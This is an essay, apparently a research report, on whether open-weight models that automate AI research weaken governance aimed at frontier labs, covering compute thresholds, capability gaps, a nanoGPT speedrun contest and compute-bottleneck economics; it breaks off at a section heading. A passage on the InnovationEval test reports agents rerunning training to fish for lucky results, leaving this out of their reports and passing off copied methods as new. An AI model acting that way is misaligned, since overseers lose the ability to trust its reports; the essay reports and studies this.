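# If open models automate AI research, does governance aimed at labs still work?

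## What do rules for AI labs assume about how AI is made?

AI governance consists of the laws, company promises and technical controls that governments and developers use to try to limit the harm powerful AI systems could do. For the most advanced systems, most of it concerns a few frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. These labs employ scarce specialists and spend billions of dollars a year on computing power, so governments have had only a few companies to ask about what is coming.

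Two developments challenge that arrangement. AI systems have begun to do the work of AI researchers and engineers, from writing code to proposing experiments, which is known as automated AI research. Some developers also publish capable models that anyone can download. If a downloaded model could do most of the research that used to require a large lab, groups that regulators don't track might be able to work at the frontier too.

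### Open and closed models

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers. These numbers, called parameters or weights, determine how the model turns an input into an output, and training is the expensive search for good values. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and either lets outsiders send the model requests over the internet or reserves it for its own staff. An open-weight model, or open model, is one whose developer publishes the file, so anyone with the hardware can run it and change it.

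"Open" means less for AI models than it does for software. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that open source traditionally means the code, data and methods are all public, but many open AI releases leave out the training data or part of the code. People who download such a model can adapt it freely but could not rebuild it from scratch. For governance, the weights are the part that matters, because anyone who wants to put the model to a new use needs them.

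Publication is also permanent. The developer of a closed model can ban a customer, add a filter or switch the model off, but the developer of an open model can do none of this to copies of the weights that others already hold. Built-in safeguards give limited protection, because fine-tuning (a short further round of training on new examples) can remove them at little cost, and Özcan and colleagues cite evidence that users sometimes weaken them by accident. Licence terms also give little protection. Meta's terms forbade military use, but its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open models as a shared international problem because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse them.

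Once a model has been released openly, nobody can recall it, so any rule has to work on the people who use it. This doesn't mean that developers should keep everything closed. On whether to release models, Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure, and that American rules penalising them would hand leadership in open models to other countries.

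### How an idea becomes a model

Making a frontier model takes research labour, data and computing power (compute), and it helps to divide compute by its use. Experiment compute is used to test ideas. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a given model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic). Inference compute is used to run the model once it exists.

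Research labour is the thinking and coding. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides it by job title. Research scientists form hypotheses, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, look for bugs and build datasets. In practice the two jobs overlap.

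Suppose a scientist suspects that a model would learn more from the same text if the easy passages came first. An engineer writes code to sort the text, trains two small models that differ only in the order of their data, and compares them. If sorting helps, the team repeats the comparison with larger models, because a gain can shrink or grow with scale. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves more compute in larger training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Someone senior then decides whether to include the idea, along with many other ideas, in the recipe for the next big model.

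The final training run begins only at this point, and it can take months. Post-training then turns the raw model into a useful one through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The company tests and releases the model, then uses inference compute to answer every question a customer asks.

Developers use data at every stage of making a model, and other models now produce a good deal of it. An employee of a frontier lab told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation.

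Final training runs get most of the public attention but account for a small part of AI developers' spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, and the final runs of its released models took 9.6% of that. Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers, spent $216 million and $141 million over twelve-month periods ending in 2025, and their final runs took 12.3% and 22.6%. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data, and models that were never released. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the computation performed than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

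If exploration costs this much, a rival who learns what worked could skip much of it. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this but Z.ai's isn't, and three companies are too few to draw a conclusion.

Automation changes the first input, labour. When an AI system does the research, a company buys that labour as inference compute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a trial in which AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The trial measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's score and the score of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of compute, or a little over $22 an hour. However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules,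 and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

### Four instruments and what they take for granted

The most direct form of lab governance is a lab's own safety commitments, set out in a frontier safety framework. The framework states which dangerous capabilities the lab will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Toner and colleagues report that several frameworks already treat the ability to automate AI research as a trigger for stricter safety and security measures. These commitments bind only the companies that make them, so they reduce risk to the extent that no one else can build models with the same dangerous capabilities. Özcan and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that one company can freely publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

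Developer laws turn some of these promises into legal duties. The main examples are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act, with its voluntary Code of Practice. Licences create duties by contract, through conditions that users accept when they download a model. Laws and licences both need an identifiable organisation with a legal address and something to lose.

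Commitments and laws also depend on the fact that few people can do frontier research and most of them work for a few firms. Pay gives some idea of how scarce they are. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer of open models, even after Epoch AI adjusts for purchasing power.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives the thresholds as 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ FLOP in the United States. Regulators like these thresholds because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts. But a threshold picks out the right models only if dangerous capability takes an enormous training run. At the chip prices and efficiency that Denain and Wu assume, a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs very roughly $12 million to $56 million,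 and a 10²⁶ FLOP run costs ten times as much. A company of MiniMax's size could pay for the smaller run out of a year's research budget.

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, an idea from banking, would make cloud providers verify who rents large numbers of AI chips and sometimes report what those customers do. These rules assume that serious AI developers rent their hardware from providers within the law's reach, and that their work looks different from other customers' work. There is some evidence that developers rent. MiniMax used only cloud services for its research and development compute, and Z.ai appears to have relied mainly on outside providers too.

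### The worry in four steps

The case that open models undermine this system can be set out as four premises, the last of which is really its conclusion.

1. Open models become able to do most research labour.
2. Talent and organisation then stop limiting who can do frontier research.
3. Compute is what remains scarce.
4. Rules aimed at labs therefore miss the new actors, and rules aimed at compute matter more.

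The first premise depends on how much AI research open models can do and how far they trail the best closed ones. It could hold even if open models lag by some months, since last year's best model may be capable enough to do the research. But Toner and colleagues warn that labs may keep their strongest models for internal research, in which case public models would fall further behind just as automation began to produce results.

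Anthropic expects that if AI development becomes substantially automated, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. With an open model, such a company would in theory have the equivalent of a frontier lab's staff. But the labs would get the same multiplier, and Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that their effective workforces will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands. The small company would also still need people to raise money, get chips and keep them running. The question is therefore who could, in practice, use an open model to do frontier research.

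The third premise has better support, though it has serious critics. Epoch AI concluded that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably could not make up the difference by inventing or copying better methods, or by distilling stronger models. *Meek Models* reaches the opposite conclusion, using a model in which returns to ever larger training runs diminish, so the advantage of the largest systems shrinks and frontier capability spreads to people with little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) adds that only very tight caps on compute would dramatically slow the discovery of better algorithms. The key question is whether compute becomes the bottleneck once research labour is cheap.

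The fourth step claims that lab rules miss the newcomers and that compute rules would catch them. The second claim may be false even if the first is true. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that governance should move to the hardware, because anyone can copy weights, just as they can copy encryption software, while chips are physical objects that an inspector can check. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, so somebody who starts from a downloaded model may never come near a threshold. Testing this step requires examining each instrument in turn to see whether labs' promises and pauses still reduce risk, whether laws and licences reach people who build on a downloaded model, whether thresholds still pick out the right models, and whether cloud providers and chip controls can identify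 who is doing the research.

The third and fourth premises are also in tension. If compute is so scarce that only frontier labs have enough, there are no new actors and the labs remain the right target. The worry applies only if compute is scarce enough to be worth controlling but still available to groups outside the labs. This is at least possible, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

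### Partial automation, full automation and runaway progress

Much of the public debate slides between three different claims about automated AI research, and the four-step argument needs only the weakest of them.

AI research is already partly automated. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty research tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works alone. At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Anthropic has used this scale to rate its own work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, though no measured part had reached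 level 5.

AI has sped up progress, but by less than those shares might suggest. METR, an independent evaluator, studied Anthropic from the inside and judged that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. Globaia reports that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times, and that its own guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup. The speedup may be modest partly because the slow steps limit the overall pace. If AI made nine tenths of a project instantaneous and the last tenth took as long as before, the whole project would go only ten times faster.

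Full automation means no person remains in the process. By Pistillo and colleagues' standard, AI systems must do the work, review it and make the decisions, including whether to start a costly training run or deploy a model. Today, people at the labs still set the broad direction and make the most consequential decisions.

Automating AI research could lead to self-sustaining acceleration, in which each generation of AI designs a better one and progress keeps speeding up. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth becomes explosive only if this feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, the tendency of each new idea to be harder to find than the last. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors is enough to produce runaway growth within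 six years. That result depends on how they calibrated the model, and full automation need not lead to runaway growth. Toner and colleagues describe a "fizzle" in which AI does more and more of the research but capabilities still level off. A large speedup could also come before full automation, a possibility that METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for leaving out of an earlier risk assessment.

Open models would upset governance aimed at labs if they could work at about level 4 on most research tasks, with a few competent people supervising. This would not require runaway progress, which could even have the opposite effect. If runaway progress began inside a frontier lab that kept its best model private, open models would fall further behind, and that lab would be the most important place to apply any rule.

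## How much AI research can open models do?

Open models weaken governance aimed at labs only if they can do AI research. There are two ways to estimate how much they can do. One is to measure how many months they trail closed models in general and assume the gap is about the same in research. The other is to give open and closed models the same piece of AI research and compare the results. Most estimates use the first method, but the few that use the second matter more, because a model's general score is an unreliable guide to how well it does research.

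### How many months behind?

Most estimates of the capability gap take an open model, find the first closed model that scored as high, and count the time between that model's release and the publication of the open model's weights. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the highest-scoring American open model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. Other well-known open models fall in between, at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

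The gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although neither it nor Fable 5.1 had changed. Moonshot had also released the model in October, before publishing its weights, so part of the original 64 days reflects that delay rather than a difference in ability.

An average evens out some of this. Epoch AI puts the average gap at three months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. That gap corresponds to about seven points on the index, roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The average changes as new models come out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gave Epoch AI's figure as about four months in September.

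Mozilla also expressed the lag as a difference in the length of task that models can handle. METR measures the length of each task by how long it takes people, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted a trend to METR's data and found that open models reach a given horizon about 4.4 months after closed ones. On the same fit, closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can manage tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open one. When the closed model's horizon is 12 hours, the open one's would be about seven, which is still long enough for a substantial piece of programming.

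The gap is wider in some subjects than in others, and hacking is the single subject where it has been measured best. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied Epoch AI's method to hacking tests and found that gap for GLM-5.3, the best open model on them. That is about twice Epoch AI's general average of three months, so the gap in research skill may differ from the average too. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's model equalled Anthropic's on three simulated networks. Anthropic had released its model in June, about five months before Moonshot published Kimi's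 weights.

Open models lagged further behind closed ones on private benchmarks than on public ones in an analysis of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. The analysis measured the time between a closed model first passing a certain score and an open model passing the same score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 passed the following January, a gap of 4.3 months. The best open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that some developers of open models let test questions get into their training data, or tuned their models to well-known tests. If so, the gap in everyday work may be larger still, because developers also train for the general kinds of task that private benchmarks contain.

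Other problems could inflate the private figure. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose copies sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. Developers of closed models have also had some exposure to the questions in two of the private tests, which could have raised their models' scores.

Kimi K3 is an exception to the pattern on at least one private test. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a set of realistic office tasks, such as building a spreadsheet from thousands of source files, that nobody outside the company has seen. Kimi K3 earned a rating of 1,543, behind Claude Fable 5 at 1,574 and ahead of every other closed model. The ratings follow the Elo system used in chess, so Claude Fable 5's 31-point lead means it would be expected to win about 54% of comparisons with Kimi K3. However, Kimi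 K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model it beat by almost 200 points.

Researchers also disagree about whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since then, while AISI found a shrinking gap in hacking over much of the same period. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single set of benchmarks is unsuited to measuring the trend, because each benchmark is only useful for models of a particular era. An old test can't separate two models that both get nearly everything right, and a new one may be so hard that both fail. All the estimates still put the best open models less than a year behind the closed models that customers can use, even though most of those open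 models come from Chinese companies with far less compute than the leading American companies.

Labs also have models that customers can't use. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with these models, and outsiders know little about how good they are at research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The best model inside a lab is therefore probably further ahead of any downloadable one than published estimates suggest, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

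### A research contest for open and closed models

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes on the same eight chips. Humans did nearly all of this work, and as of April 2026, AI agents held four places in the official history.

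The contest uses a tiny model, but some of its ideas have spread to large ones. An optimiser is the rule that sets the size and direction of each adjustment to a model's weights during training. The third speedrun record introduced an optimiser called Muon, which developers later used to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two large open models.

One version of the speedrun counts training steps instead of minutes and mostly concerns the optimiser. In August 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect used it for the most direct comparison so far of open and closed models as researchers. Its paper, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, covers 153 runs by 18 models, the longest of which lasted more than a week. Each agent had eight Nvidia H200 chips and no internet access. It received the training script for a model with 124 million parameters, a page of rules and an instruction to keep reducing the number of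 steps. It was told that a better method existed but not what it was.

The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps, and the best human recipe needed 2,600. Prime Intellect scored each agent by how much of that 690-step gap it closed. An agent that got down to 2,945 steps would have closed half of it. To claim a record, the agent had to train its recipe eight times from fixed random starting points, and a program that it couldn't edit checked the average. A recipe had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck.

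The figures below, from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, show the best run for each of the open models and for some of the closed ones. Kimi K3 appears twice because Prime Intellect ran it in two harnesses. A harness is the software that lets a model run commands, edit files and keep notes.

| Model | Weights | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Share of gap closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
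| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3, Prime Intellect's harness | Open | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's harness | Open | 3,135 | 2,974 | 45.8% | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 3,200 | 3,150 | 20.3% | 1.8 |
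| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 3,205 | 3,205 | 12.3% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | Open | 3,240 | 3,240 | 7.2% | 1.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | Open | none | none | none | none |

Kimi K3 finished ten steps behind Claude Opus 5. That gap is too small to show which model is better, because two runs of the same model in the same harness were about 54 steps apart after a day. Fable 5's lead of more than 200 steps is too large to attribute to such variation. Its best run lasted more than twice as long as Kimi K3's, but it was already 115 steps ahead after 24 hours, and Prime Intellect found that it led at equal time, equal number of experiments and equal text output.

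The best open model of the summer was about as good at this task as the second-best closed model, and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other open models were much weaker. Someone using GLM 5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, both only a few months old, would have got less than half as far.

These positions don't follow from general ability. Artificial Analysis rates Kimi K3 about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on its overall index, but in the speedrun Kimi K3 closed 52% of the gap, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8 and 8% for GPT-5.5. GLM 5.3 is newer than GLM 5.2 and leads the open models on Epoch AI's hacking tests, yet it set no record. It may have worked poorly with its harness, which Anthropic designed for its own models. Prime Intellect also reports that models differed in how they handled errors and restarts. A group that chose a model for AI research by its benchmark scores could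 therefore have chosen the wrong one.

The scores are also best cases. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs of a model, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising. A group with the same model and a single attempt would probably do worse.

### How the agents worked

Almost all the models found the same good ideas: limiting the size of updates, keeping the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training. They differed mainly in how they ran experiments.

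Two training runs with the same recipe give slightly different results if they use different seeds, which set the random numbers each run starts from. Weaker models often abandoned an approach after one poor result on a single seed. Some blamed the idea when their own code had crashed. Grok 4.5, a closed model, lost the same useful technique twice through bugs it had introduced. Stronger models ran borderline ideas on three seeds, and ran all eight only when those results justified it. They also retried failed techniques after the recipe had changed, since a technique that did nothing before might now help.

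In the rules, Prime Intellect deliberately gave the agents an estimate of the random variation that was slightly too large. More than half of the agents measured the variation themselves instead of trusting the figure, and their runs cluster near the top of the results. Many of these agents also discovered that the same recipe on the same seed gives slightly different results, because the chips don't always do their arithmetic in the same order. Prime Intellect had deliberately not mentioned this. This variation is much smaller, so an agent that knew about it could compare two recipes on the same seed and detect improvements that the larger variation would otherwise hide.

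Kimi K3 showed several of the better habits. It deleted two parts of its earlier record-setting recipe after a new step made them useless. It also ran side studies before using chip time. Muon uses a short formula to even out the strength of an update in different directions, and Kimi K3 found that the formula's results were uneven. It wrote a small numerical model of the formula, noticed that its first attempt produced invalid numbers, and fixed it. It then found settings that were close to perfect in the numerical model, but training with them gave a slightly worse result than before, so it decided against them.

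DeepSeek V4 Pro was less successful, but its approach was not foolish. It simulated several update rules on an ordinary processor and found that its target was mathematically impossible. It set a new target, then found that its rescaling had erased the quantity it was trying to measure. After another failure, it dropped the idea without running the expensive experiment.

Kimi K3, the best open model, did the work of a competent research engineer for days without help, which is about level 4 on Epoch AI's scale of automation. But it worked on only one kind of task, trying to improve a training recipe against a score that a computer could check within minutes or hours.

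None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. All the winning ingredients resembled published techniques, and Prime Intellect could not tell whether the contest or the models explained the lack of novelty. An earlier experiment suggests that the models are good at combining known ideas. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), published in May, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made around 10,000 runs, and Claude reached 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. Kimi K3 also reached 2,930 three months later, without internet access. The starting recipes and checks differed, so the comparison is rough, but the three-month gap is consistent with general estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones.

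By August, humans had lowered the record by nearly 400 steps, to 2,600, and none of the agents matched it. Prime Intellect also cites a test by Intology, another AI company, in which agents had about 2.7 days on eight chips and recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made on the speedrun in five months.

### Inventing a new method

Most of the speedrun rewards patient improvement of a known recipe. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether a model could carry out a whole research project and invent a new technique. Their evaluation, InnovationEval, is built around a recent post-training paper that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the paper, 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent their own post-training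 method. Both models started from a strong existing method and were scored on how much of SDPO's improvement over that method they could match.

Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method made training much slower. When training times were similar and improvements outside the task were excluded, Sol achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although the same model had closed four fifths of the speedrun gap with about half as much chip time.

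The agents' reports were misleading too. When the agents could not make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better result. Fable 5's working notes described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing. Sol's report left out its own reruns. Both reports presented the methods as new without properly acknowledging the earlier work behind them.

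Agents had tried similar tricks in earlier speedrun experiments, so Prime Intellect required eight runs for each claim, on seeds that the agent couldn't choose. A separate AI monitor found no cheating in hundreds of hourly checks, and the company then switched it off. The difference suggests that some of the agents' good behaviour in the speedrun came from the people who designed the contest. A group that uses AI researchers on a new problem has to design such checks itself, which takes enough expertise to know where the agent could mislead it.

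Besides lacking ideas, the models had trouble carrying out a known method. The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer closed models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but neither matched the original result. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO without saying so, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper.

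All of these models are closed. InnovationEval included no open models, but they would have had to beat the strongest commercial models of the time to do well. The result also covers only one technique and mostly models from mid-2026. Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

### Work that a computer can't score

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, because the model can then train on millions of attempts. This has produced fast progress in mathematics and coding. Reinforcement learning helps less with decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right.

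METR's tests used to consist largely of checkable tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents results that also cover longer and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks that called for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which its own staff do routinely, and the staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

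A shadow evaluation tests an agent's judgment on actual research. The agent works on a question from an unpublished project, so it cannot look up the answer, and the project's human authors then review its work. In a July 2026 trial with two such questions, the agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. A repeat with different software and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, another closed model, had the same kinds of failure.

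The agents in these trials could write the code and run the experiments, but they fell short at the parts of research before and after that, such as deciding what would count as an answer and recognising when they didn't have one. The agents' success in Anthropic's safety trial is consistent with this, because humans had set up the task for them.

### What a small group could hand over

The speedrun is already out of date as a measure of open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out two months later and, on Raschka's figures, scores above Claude Fable 5, which won the speedrun in August. Amazon's Ergo scores about the same as Fable 5. If research skill followed general scores, a group could now download a model able to close about four fifths of the gap to the human record. Kimi K3's result is a reason to take that inference seriously, though GLM 5.3 is a reason for caution.

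On present evidence, such a group could give an open model most of a research engineer's work. The model could write and debug training code and run experiments for several days. It could also tune a recipe or test a list of known ideas, if somebody had defined a reliable measure of success. Cloutier and colleagues judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success, so this ability extends beyond contests.

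The group could not safely rely on the model to choose the research question, invent a method as good as a strong recent paper's, or judge whether its own results were true. No closed model has done these things reliably in the tests either, so frontier labs have the same problem, although they have many more people to make the decisions and may have better unreleased models.

How far this supports the first premise depends on what "most research labour" means. Open models can probably do most of the hours of work in a project whose goal is easy to measure, but they can't yet make most of the decisions. If engineering takes little human effort, each person with good research judgment can direct many more experiments. That judgment would then become more valuable, which counts against the second premise, that talent would stop limiting who can work at the frontier. The extra experiments would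 also need chips. Kimi K3's best result took eight H200s for three and a half days and involved a model thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3.

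## If research labour becomes cheap, does compute become the bottleneck?

An idea for training AI models is worth little until somebody tests it, which takes chips. If open models supplied ideas and code for almost nothing, a group could end up with more promising experiments than it had chips to run. But extra thinking can also save chips. A researcher with plenty of time can rule out bad ideas on paper and choose tests that settle several questions at once, as Kimi K3 did when it modelled part of Muon on its own before using any chip time. Compute becomes the bottleneck only if these savings are too small to offset the demand from extra experiments.

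In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the first attempt to estimate it for AI research.

### How far labour can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu treat research effort, F, as the product of two inputs: experiment compute, K, and research labour, L. They combine the two with a formula that economists use for many industries:

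$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The formula has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles effort. The exponents determine how much a shortage of one input reduces effort. When σ is close to 0, effort roughly equals the scarcer input, and more of the other adds almost nothing. When σ is above 1, a group can make up for a lack of one input with enough of the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^γ × L^(1−γ).

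Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and a lab starts with one unit of each, so its effort is 1. AI then multiplies its research labour by 100 while its compute stays fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, both exponents are −1, and effort becomes 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98. More labour would shrink the second term in the denominator, but the first would stay at 0.5, so effort could never exceed 2. At an elasticity of 1, effort is the square root of 100, or 10, and at 2.58 it is about 35.

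| Elasticity | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.89 | about 7 | about 300 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 1.49 | about 22 | no limit |
| 2.58 | about 35 | no limit |

Compute is a severe bottleneck only when the elasticity is well below 1. Discussions of this model usually treat 1 as the dividing line because a ceiling exists only below it, but at 0.89 the ceiling is so high that no research group would reach it soon.

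By the same arithmetic, which assumes constant returns, a group with as much research labour as a frontier lab but a hundredth of its experiment compute would manage 2% of the lab's effort at an elasticity of 0.5, 10% at 1, and 35% at 2.58. If labour were free, whether such a group was negligible or a serious competitor would depend on the elasticity.

### Opposite answers from the same data

Nobody can vary a lab's inputs at random, so Whitfill and Wu inferred the elasticity from what companies bought. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company trying to keep its costs down will use more compute per researcher. The more easily compute replaces people, the further it will shift:

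$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \text{constant}$$

H is the number of human staff, w is their wage and r is the price of compute. An elasticity of 2.58 means that when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, companies use about 2.6% more compute per employee.

Whitfill and Wu use data on OpenAI from 2016, Google DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although these ranges add up to only 25. Their first estimate from these data is 2.58, which would mean labour and compute can easily replace each other.

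However, the first model ignores the growth of frontier models, which meant that a near-frontier experiment took far more compute in 2024 than in 2016. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, defined as its experiment compute divided by the training compute of its frontier models. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, an elasticity of zero means that extra research labour can't make up for a lack of experiments.

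Both results come from the same price changes. The price of a FLOP fell steeply relative to wages, and companies bought far more compute per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for labour. But frontier training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they had no good replacement for those experiments.

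Neither number is solid. For headcount, Whitfill and Wu had figures for total staff but not for researchers. Where they lacked company accounts, they estimated wages from job postings and salary websites. Their figures for experiment compute are weaker still. A press report had put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Denain and Wu put final training runs at less than a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. The two accounts probably differ so much because the press report counted much more than final runs as training.

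If the ratio of experiment compute to training compute is wrong by the same factor throughout, the first estimate is unaffected because the constant absorbs the error. The second estimate has a more serious problem, because fixing this ratio also fixes the number of frontier experiments, so the data contain no variation in the input that the second model is about. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that the second estimate "could be badly wrong".

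The first estimate still has problems. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of frontier models should have barely changed the estimate, but it fell from 2.58 to zero. The 2.58 figure also depends on the choice of data and method. Whitfill and Wu got 1.49 using only the years from 2020, with a margin of error wide enough to include 1, and 0.89 when they calculated compute prices in another way. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, which is generous given that 0.89 is below 1 and 2.58 is above it. However, the table above shows that 0.89 is still far from a tight bottleneck.

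The two estimates therefore shouldn't carry much weight in an argument about governance, and quoting only one amounts to choosing a conclusion. The reason they differ is more useful. The first model is right if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and the second is right if they have to test ideas near full size.

### Do small experiments predict large ones?

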